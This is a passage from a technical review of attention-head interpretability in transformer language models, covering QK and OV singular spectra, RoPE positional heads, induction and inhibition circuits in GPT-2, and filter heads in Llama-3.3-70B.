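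Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and the strength of this behaviour ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads all had ρ in the lowest 7 to 30%, depending on the model.

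A head that matches content at any distance has to rely on the coordinate pairs that RoPE rotates slowly, because the fast pairs would disrupt the match. Its weights for the fast pairs can then shrink, which leaves the QK matrix with many weak directions and a low effective rank. If so, low rank is a by-product of ignoring position. This mechanism would also explain why effective rank predicts retrieval and stable rank doesn't. No one seems to have computed ρ and effective rank for the same heads. Doing so would show whether effective rank still predicts retrieval among heads with equal ρ.

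### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that attend mainly by position in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. They call these heads slash-dominant because each produces a line parallel to the diagonal in a table of attention weights. A head is slash-dominant at distance Δ if it gives, on average, at least 10% of its attention to the token Δ places back. On prompts of 6,000 tokens, Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B all have dozens of these heads. Most attend to the current token (Δ = 0) or the previous one, and a few attend as far as four tokens back.

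Previous-token heads hardly depend on content. Head 26 in layer 14 of Llama-3-8B puts 52% of its attention on the previous token in real text and 70% in strings of random tokens.

Before applying RoPE, Cheng and colleagues stacked each head's queries for all the tokens into one matrix and its keys into another. For each matrix, they counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the sum of its squared entries. The table compares these counts with the same measure for the weights in four of their heads.

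| Head | Attends to | d_h | Queries | Keys | W_Q | W_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 14, head 26 | Previous token | 128 | 1 | 23 | 80 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 21, head 15 | Previous token | 128 | 1 | 33 | 109 | 105 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 0, head 1 | Two to four back | 256 | 3 | 1 | 210 | 194 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 0, head 4 | Itself | 256 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

In the top three rows, the queries or the keys are almost rank-one, although the weights that produce them use most of the available directions. Usually only one of the two is this concentrated. In the Llama-3-8B head, a single direction accounts for 96.5% of the sum of squares for queries but 78.8% for keys.

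These figures include the average query and key, which Lee and Balasubramanian subtract before measuring keys or scores. Rank one here mostly means that every token has nearly the same query. The residual stream is much more varied, since the vectors entering the Llama-3-8B head need 400 directions to reach 95%.

Weights of high rank can produce rank-one queries if the incoming vectors share a large component in the right direction. In the Llama-3-8B head, the strongest direction of W_Q accounts for 18% of the sum of the matrix's squared singular values. If this direction also dominates the queries, the squared component of the residual stream along it must be about 130 times the average along the other directions.

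Cheng and colleagues traced the source of the shared component in layer 0, where the head reads the token embeddings directly. In Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, all the embeddings make a similar angle with one direction, which W_Q and W_K amplify. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shared component comes from a learned bias that the model adds to every query and key, so a spectrum computed from the two weight matrices cannot reveal it. For head 6 in that layer, one direction holds 99.9% of the total squared length of the keys. Without the bias, the strongest direction of W_K would account for only about 17% of a typical token's key.

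### How RoPE turns constant queries and keys into a pattern

In a model without RoPE, a head with the same key for every token would attend equally to all of them, because softmax ignores a constant. RoPE changes this by rotating the keys by different angles. Cheng and colleagues write the score as a sum over the head's coordinate pairs:

score(i, j) ∝ Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l)

Here θ_l is the angle by which RoPE rotates pair l per token of distance. A_l is the product of the lengths of the query and key in that pair, and φ_l depends on the angle between them. A_l and φ_l generally vary from token to token, but if all tokens have the same query and the same key, both are constant and the score depends only on the distance i − j.

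For the score to peak at distance Δ, each φ_l has to be close to −θ_l Δ, so that every cosine is close to 1 there. As the distance moves away from Δ, the cosines of the fastest-turning pairs drop first. One token away from the peak, a pair that turns by one radian per token has lost 46% of its contribution, while a pair that turns by a thousandth of a radian has lost less than a millionth. The slower pair adds almost the same amount to both tokens' scores, so it can't help the head distinguish them.

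Cheng and colleagues confirmed experimentally that the fast pairs matter most. They left about a tenth of the pairs unrotated, taking them from the fast, medium or slow third. The share of attention at the head's preferred distance fell most when the unrotated pairs were fast and least when they were slow.

They also prove that training can produce such a head. Their model has two attention layers and learns to predict a number from examples in its prompt. Gradient descent first trains the layer 1 head to put nearly all its attention on the previous token, then trains layer 2 to find the example that matches the question. But the proof assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It assumes that all the embeddings share a fixed component, that the layer 1 head can use only that component, and that the cosines add up to a sharp peak. The theorem therefore shows that these conditions are sufficient,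 but doesn't show that real heads need them.

The same head can have a very high rank after RoPE is applied. Each cosine in the sum adds at most two to the rank of the score matrix, so 64 pairs can raise it to 128 even when queries and keys each have rank one. A head that attends only to the previous token needs a high-rank score matrix because its scores have to separate every token from its neighbours. Lee measured scores after RoPE, so slash-dominant heads could be near the top of that ranking but near the bottom of one based on unrotated queries.

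### Weight rank and activation rank

Most slash-dominant heads attend to nearby tokens, so Autonomy-of-Heads should classify them as streaming heads with high-rank weights. This holds for at least one head. Yang and colleagues use head 11 in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B as an example of a streaming head with a flat QK spectrum, and Cheng and colleagues list the corresponding head in the instruction-tuned model as slash-dominant at distances 1 and 2. Their list does not include head 20, which Yang and colleagues chose from the same layer as an example of a retrieval head.

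Low rank in the weights and low rank in the activations therefore seem to occur in different heads, which fits what the heads do. A retrieval head has to compare the content of tokens, so its queries and keys must vary with the text, even if its weights favour some directions. A head that attends by position needs queries and keys that hardly vary, and weights of almost any rank can produce these.

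The evidence for this contrast is still indirect. Yang and colleagues did not measure the rank of queries and keys on text. Cheng and colleagues measured W_Q and W_K separately, not the QK product, and their table of weight ranks covers only slash-dominant heads. Computing both ranks for every head in one model would be a simple check of the contrast.

Head 4 in layer 0 of Gemma-7B is an exception. It puts essentially all its attention on the current token, yet W_Q and W_K each need only 10 of 256 directions to reach 95%. Its QK matrix is presumably concentrated too, so a rule that equates low weight rank with retrieval would probably misclassify it. The heads close to rank 1 that Qasim and colleagues found in layer 0 of three other models could be similar.

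Attending to distant tokens isn't always a sign of retrieval either. Using a much lower threshold of 0.1% of attention, Cheng and colleagues found heads in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that favour fixed distances of 500 tokens or more. These heads' queries or keys are also close to rank one, and the pattern again persists when the input is random tokens.

The two kinds of rank lead to different ways of saving resources. Autonomy-of-Heads saves memory by limiting how far some heads can attend. Cheng and colleagues removed directions of W_Q and W_K that text rarely uses, in heads where few directions carry most of the signal. This cut the query and key parameters by 5.9% in Llama-3-8B and 6.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. The LongBench average went from 38.60 to 38.00 for Llama and from 37.80 to 37.84 for Qwen, but code completion scores fell by 13.3 and 6.5 points, respectively. When Yang and colleagues restricted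 the wrong heads, code was the least affected category. One possible reason is that completing code depends heavily on exact nearby positions, which slash-dominant heads provide.

Models with linear attention may behave differently. Each of their heads summarizes all earlier tokens in one fixed-size matrix. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that retrieval in these models depends on preserving the low-rank dynamics of some heads' summary matrices. Each matrix combines keys with values, so its rank has no exact counterpart in the heads discussed here.

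### Theory about QK spectra and localized attention

In *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024) study theoretically when attention depends on only a few tokens. By a concentrated spectrum they mean eigenvalues that lie close to a shared nonzero value, which is called a flat spectrum elsewhere in this literature. The result therefore does not seem to explain the link between low rank and retrieval, although the title may suggest that it does.

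They work with the eigenvalues w₁, w₂, … of the QK matrix multiplied by a covariance matrix that describes how tokens vary. The result depends largely on the ratio

ξ = Σw / √(Σw²)

When ξ is close to zero, all tokens contribute about equally, but when ξ is large and each eigenvalue is small, only a few tokens contribute. For example, 64 eigenvalues of 0.1 sum to 6.4 and give a ξ of 8, while a single eigenvalue of 6.4 gives a ξ of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ξ can't exceed the square root of the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so in this theory a very low rank prevents attention from localizing.

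This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' results because the two papers measure different things. The eigenvalues of real QK matrices are much smaller than their singular values, and one spectrum can be flat while the other is steep. Bao and colleagues also define localization by which tokens influence training, not by how sharply attention peaks. In their simulations, eigenvalues that varied less around the same mean made the attention weights *more* even.

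The theory also rests on strong assumptions. It covers one layer with a symmetric QK matrix and a simplified softmax, and it treats text as a random walk in which each token's vector equals the previous one plus Gaussian noise. Still, in a real single-layer model trained on WikiText-2, a penalty that pushed the eigenvalues towards the localized regime improved perplexity. Bao and colleagues say they can't yet explain why localization helps.

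### Output-value matrices

All of this evidence concerns where heads attend, which reveals little about what they write. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes this point formally for methods that score heads by how much attention they give to relevant tokens. Two heads with identical attention patterns get the same score even if their output weights differ completely. Ranking heads by QK rank also ignores their output weights.

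No study seems to have served as an OV counterpart to Autonomy-of-Heads by ranking heads by the spectra of their OV matrices and then testing what the heads at the extremes do. The closest measurements are still those that Yamagiwa and colleagues made on the separate value and output matrices of GPT-2 small.

Researchers who classify heads by their OV matrices usually look at the signs of the eigenvalues. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how positive eigenvalues identify copying heads, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. The test uses the OV matrix together with the model's input and output embeddings, so that it maps tokens to tokens. A common summary score is

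Σλ / Σ|λ|

where the λ are the eigenvalues. It runs from −1, when all are negative, to 1, when all are positive. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies this score to a one-layer model with two heads. One head copies the tokens it attends to, while the other has a QK matrix with a score of −0.65, which the paper interprets as suppressing attention.

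The score is independent of rank. An OV matrix with one positive eigenvalue and one with 64 equal positive eigenvalues both score 1, although the first can copy only one feature and the second can copy 64.

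## What single singular directions do in known circuits

A head can use most of its rank across all the text it processes but only one or two directions for a particular task. To find these directions, researchers work out what each of the head's singular directions reads or writes, then delete or rescale it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Directions as groups of words

Millidge and Black (2022) examined OV matrices this way, mainly in GPT-2 medium. Each OV direction writes along a fixed vector u_k in the residual stream. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token. Millidge and Black applied this matrix to u_k alone to list the tokens that the direction promotes.

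In the later layers, many of these lists have a clear theme. Head 10 in layer 22, for example, has separate directions for tokens about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. A direction can also write with a negative sign, which promotes the tokens at the opposite end of its list. The two ends sometimes have opposite meanings, such as fire and ice. The strongest direction usually just separates common tokens from rare ones. Lists from early layers often make no sense, and the method had much less success with QK matrices. Millidge and Black counted interpretable directions only for MLP matrices, so their case for OV matrices rests on examples.

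On a prompt that strongly suggests the word "fire", deleting one head's fire direction lowered the probability of "fire" much more than deleting the head's other directions. Deleting an ice direction raised the probability of "fire". But deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work.

As a control, Millidge and Black made lists from random matrices and found no themes. This shows that the subspace a head writes to is meaningful, but not that the singular directions are more meaningful than other directions in it. If everything a head writes concerns the media, a random mixture of its directions might also promote media words. A better control would rotate the head's own directions at random and make lists from the results.

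### When singular values are close

An early objection to this work was that singular directions are not always well defined. Suppose two directions have the same singular value σ. Together they contribute

σ (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ)

to the matrix. Rotating u₁ and u₂ within their plane, and v₁ and v₂ by the same angle within theirs, leaves this sum unchanged. The rotated vectors are therefore an equally valid decomposition, and only the planes have a definite meaning. A theme found in one of the two directions would be an accident of the software that computed them.

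When singular values are close but not equal, their directions are well defined, but a small change to the matrix can rotate them a lot. For example, in a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 and 0.96 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing each zero to 0.02 turns both singular directions by 22.5 degrees. This matters for attention heads because many have fairly flat spectra.

Millidge and Black replied that this was probably not a major problem for their results. Their original graph made the spectrum look flatter than it was because its scale included the near-zero values beyond the 64th. In the corrected graph, the singular values decline roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none is very close to its neighbours. If the largest is near 10, each value is on average about 4% smaller than the one before it. For the QK matrices of GPT-2 small, the average drop is about 2%.

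Whether such gaps are wide enough depends on how much the matrix might change. Folding in the layer-normalization gains or including the biases could easily change it by more than a few percent. The strongest few directions are less sensitive to such changes because the singular values fall faster at the top of the spectrum.

### Directions that connect two heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) searched GPT-2 small for directions that one head writes and a later head reads. They used the indirect object identification task, in which the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out in 2022 which heads are involved. Heads are numbered by layer and position, both from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

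Head 3.0 detects that "John" appears twice. Four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) use this to write a signal at the last token, which reduces the attention that a mover head, 9.9, gives to the repeated name. The mover head copies whichever name it attends to, which is now "Mary".

To measure how strongly two heads are connected, Merullo and colleagues used the composition score of Elhage and colleagues:

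score = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

W₁ is the OV matrix of the earlier head, and W₂ is the OV or QK matrix of the later one, with the QK matrix transposed if the signal enters through the queries. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when the later head responds strongly to the directions the earlier head writes. The score was too noisy to use on whole matrices because pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

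Splitting W₁ into its singular directions shows why. A single direction always writes along u_k, so its own score is

c_k = ‖W₂u_k‖ / ‖W₂‖

The singular value cancels out. The score of the whole matrix is a weighted average of these:

score² = Σ σ_k² c_k² / Σ σ_k²

If a head has 64 equally strong directions and one has a c_k four times as large as the others, the whole matrix's score is only 11% higher than it would be without that connection. Ordinary variation between heads can easily hide that difference.

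Single directions have much clearer scores. Direction 8.6.2, the third strongest in head 8.6 because numbering starts at zero, scores with the mover head five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's directions. The highest of 64 random values would typically be a little over two standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads have similar outliers. Head 3.0 has two outliers, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which connect it to the inhibition heads.

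### Deleting and scaling a channel

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. Their inhibition score is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the direction with the highest composition score from one inhibition head lowers the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the effect is small. The other three inhibition heads still work normally in each test, which probably limits the drop.

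They also tried the reverse, keeping only one direction in each inhibition head.

| Directions kept in each inhibition head | Inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All 64 | 0.7 |
| The one with the highest composition score | 0.3 |
| The one with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

A single direction out of 64 is enough to produce over 40% of the effect. The direction with the largest singular value produces almost none of it, so a method that kept only the largest singular values could remove the channel. The heads' other directions also contribute, since the single direction leaves more than half of the effect unaccounted for.

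A high composition score doesn't guarantee that a direction matters for the task. Direction 8.3.0 has the highest composition score with the mover head, but deleting it lowers the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems instead to find words that would plausibly continue the text.

The inhibition signal in direction 8.10.1 represents a position in the text. Merullo and colleagues showed this by replacing the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the vector that the direction writes. They used 200 prompts, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first. With one sign, the mover head attended less to the first name in the sentence, and with the other it attended less to the second, regardless of which name came first. Random heads and directions outside the channel did not have this effect.

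Interventions of this kind can mislead, because pushing a model along a direction may activate a path it doesn't normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the channel's values between pairs of nearly identical prompts. On average, this removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and switched its answer in 35% of cases. A baseline from earlier work had no useful effect (−8% and 0%). The channel's directions come straight from the weights, but they did nearly as well as a vector optimized for the task, which reached 111.5% and 45.1%.

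A narrow channel also has limited capacity. In another test, the model reads a list of items, then the same list with one missing, and has to name the missing item. Changing one inhibition direction could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last item. Changing three, one from each of three heads, could select items in between, but this broke down at around nine or ten items. When Merullo and colleagues set these three values to suit the position of the correct answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three items. With eight items it rose to about 51%, the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four. This suggests that the model makes poor use of the channel, although the intervention is not a practical fix because it requires knowing where the answer is.

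### How far these tests answer the objection

The causal tests partly address the objection about close singular values, because adding a vector to the residual stream has the same effect no matter how the vector was found. Mixing directions is also more likely to hide a channel than to create one. If 8.6.2 were an arbitrary mixture of several directions, its high composition score would probably be spread among them.

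The tests don't establish whether a channel lies exactly along a singular direction or how many dimensions it has. Directions 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 are next to each other in the spectrum, and moving along a diagonal of their plane changed which name the mover head avoided. Head 3.0 may have a single channel that the decomposition split in two. Repeating the tests after randomly rotating directions with similar singular values would show how much the results depend on the exact decomposition.

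The objection also makes a negative result harder to interpret. Head 4.11 attends to the previous token and adds information about it to the current one. Head 5.5, an induction head, reads this information through its keys to continue repeated patterns. Merullo and colleagues found no outlying direction for this connection, possibly because head 4.11 has to pass on which of many thousands of tokens came before, and a single number can't represent this well. But a narrower channel could also have gone unnoticed if several directions with similar singular values share it. Merullo and colleagues tested only this pair of heads, so the result may not hold for induction heads in general.

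Pythia-160M also has an inhibition head with one dominant direction, so these channels are not unique to GPT-2. RoPE makes the method harder to extend to current models because it leaves no single QK matrix to use in the composition score.

### How many directions one attention score uses

A composition score depends only on the weights. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) instead splits each attention score that GPT-2 small computes on particular texts into a sum of 64 contributions, one for each QK direction.

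Franco and Crovella append a 1 to each token's vector to include the biases. They find the largest set of contributions to the score that adds up to zero or less, treat it as noise, and count the rest. If the contributions are 10, 3, 2 and −5, the last three cancel, so they count one direction.

When a head gives more than half of its attention to one token other than the first, the number of singular directions involved is usually 20 or fewer and often only two or three. This held both on 256 prompts for the name task and on ordinary text. The directions are spread through the spectrum, so the low counts don't come from low-rank weights. The heads differ in ways that fit their functions.

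| Head | Job | QK directions used regularly |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | Mainly one |
| 8.6 | Attends to the repeated name | About six |
| 9.9 | Attends to the name to copy | About a dozen |
| 3.0 | Finds an earlier copy of the same token | Many |

A low count is weak evidence by itself. If all 64 contributions were random numbers drawn with mean zero, and their total were positive and of typical size, the rule would still leave only about four. Stronger evidence is that each head tends to use the same directions across prompts, and a different small set when it isn't attending strongly to any token.

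The figure of one direction for head 4.11 is also an oversimplification. With a single direction, all queries with the same sign along it would rank the keys in the same order, so other directions probably help the head shift its attention along the text. The rule ignores negative contributions, which Franco and Crovella acknowledge are important for stopping a head from attending.

Head 8.6 uses about six singular directions of its QK matrix here to determine where it attends. This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' finding of one dominant direction in the same head, because that direction belongs to the OV matrix and determines what the head writes. The mover head may need several of its own QK directions to read that signal, since a vector that is a single singular direction for one head can be a combination of many for another.

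Franco and Crovella also removed single signals by deleting only the part of an earlier head's output that lies in the directions a later head uses. This changed the length of the residual-stream vector by less than 1% in most cases, but it made the model worse at the name task for almost every connection they tested. Doubling the signal instead made the model better. However, some deletions improved the model's answers even though they lowered a mover head's attention score.

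### Several functions in one head

To find which singular directions a whole task needs, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, gave each one in GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. They trained these weights to keep the model's output close to the original predictions while setting as many weights as possible to zero. In OV and MLP matrices, they replaced a deleted direction's value with its value on an altered version of the prompt.

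On the name task, keeping about 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 70%, compared with 79% for the full model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.21. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values instead gave a much higher divergence. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions when MLP matrices are included, so 9% is still roughly 3,000.

On a task where the model has to name a year later than a given one, Ahmad and colleagues removed 95% of the directions, and the pruned model gave the same answer as the original only 33% of the time. Many answers are correct in this task, so a different answer isn't necessarily wrong.

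They also looked for separate functions within single heads. In the QK matrix of mover head 9.6, direction 7 adds 3.5 on average to the scores of names and subtracts 4.4 from those of verbs. Direction 28 also raises the scores of names, especially when they first appear. In one prompt, it adds 5.2 for the first "Kevin" and 2.1 for the second. In head 9.9, direction 16 gives the second mention of a name a score 2.3 lower than the first, which should help the head avoid repeating the name.

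The labels are less certain than the numbers. Direction 28 also adds 2.9 to 3.9 for the word "and", more than for some names. The objection about close singular values applies most strongly to directions this far down a spectrum. Ahmad and colleagues interpreted these directions from their contributions on example prompts rather than by deleting them one at a time. The head adds all the contributions together before the softmax, so these functions jointly produce one attention pattern.

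Ahmad and colleagues found OV directions in GPT-2 that promote "he" or "she" and tested their causal effect. For a prompt such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", the model should continue with "he". They replaced each direction's value with its average over prompts about the other gender, then repeated the test with the change amplified.

| Strength of the change | "He" switched to "she" | "She" switched to "he" |
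|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| Five times | 100% | 100% |

At normal strength, the change reliably switches the answer only from "he" to "she". Ahmad and colleagues describe the control over pronouns as perfect, but this requires amplifying the change. They add it just before the unembedding, where a large enough vector that favours one pronoun will always determine the answer. The results at normal strength are therefore better evidence of what the model uses, and they suggest that other parts of the model support "she".

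A word list shows which words a direction would promote, but not whether the direction responds to the relevant part of the text. For example, one direction in head 11.7 promotes "herself", "her" and "she", and its singular value of 22 is more than twice that of any other direction in the paper's table. But its average value is 0.76 for prompts about men and 0.77 for prompts about women, so it can't help the model choose a pronoun, and training set its weight almost to zero.

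### Filter heads in Llama-70B

The experiments above use small models from 2019 or similar ones. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and a head dimension of 128. Their prompts list several objects and then ask for the one of a certain type, such as the fruit. Some heads in the middle layers attend from the end of the prompt to the correct item. Like retrieval heads, these filter heads look up tokens by content.

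To test whether the query represents the type of object, Sen Sharma and colleagues copied it from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list. Copying the queries of 79 heads, under 2% of the total, made the model choose the item matching the copied request 86% of the time. When the researchers blocked these heads from moving information from the list to the end of the prompt, accuracy on questions the model normally answers correctly fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to 79 random heads.

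They then tried copying only some of the query's components along the singular directions of the QK matrix. They trained a mask to select directions on questions about object types and tested the same directions on questions about professions.

| Heads from which directions were copied | Success on object types | Success on professions |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 62.7% | 42.0% |
| Heads below layer 52 | 81.1% | 77.3% |
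| The 79 filter heads only | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The selected directions work about as well as whole queries. The 86% result relied on averaging queries over several prompts, which adds 7 to 10 points, and the test of directions didn't use averaging. Success also rises when directions from later layers are left out, so some of the directions the mask selected evidently lower it on balance.

This extends the earlier results to a much larger model, but it does not show channels of only one or two dimensions. A single mask has to work for every type, including fruit, vehicles and animals, so the selected directions must together distinguish them. Sen Sharma and colleagues also ignored RoPE when they computed the singular directions. This may matter little for filter heads, because the whole queries they copied before rotation still worked in the new prompts.

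### Rebuilding attention from simpler heads

If heads combine many small jobs, one could try to rebuild a layer from a larger number of simpler heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal report from Anthropic in 2025, describe such an attempt. They trained a layer with many heads to reproduce the output of an ordinary attention layer, with a penalty that favours low-rank heads. For each head, the penalty is

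(N_QK × N_OV)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where N_QK and N_OV are the sums of the singular values of its two products.

The range of β is chosen so that the penalty favors splitting unrelated jobs across heads but keeping a single complex job in one head. Two rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C" each need one QK direction and one OV direction, and all singular values are 1. With β = 0.75, a head that handles both rules has a penalty of 4^0.75, or about 2.8, while two separate heads have a total penalty of 2. An induction head might need ten QK directions to find a match and ten OV directions to copy the result, which gives a penalty of 100^0.75, or about 32. Splitting the copying among ten heads would raise the total to about 56, because each head would still need all ten QK directions.

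The layer learned some heads that implement single rules and others that appear to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and Jermyn and colleagues couldn't solve the training problems. They suspect poor optimization was the cause and think the approach could still work. The attempt therefore provides little evidence about whether real heads are made of low-rank parts.

Their later experiments, on an 18-layer model, better indicate how many OV directions a job needs. They trained a replacement for a layer in which each of 100,000 learned features moves one dimension of information, using a combination of the original heads' attention patterns. Features that use similar combinations form clusters, and a large cluster suggests a job that moves many dimensions at once. The cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no preferred number of dimensions. If jobs were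 either very simple or very complex, the clusters would have fallen into two groups, one small and one large.

Many features also drew on several heads. When Jermyn and colleagues limited each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. A singular direction in one head may therefore be only part of a mechanism, even when deleting that direction has a measurable effect.
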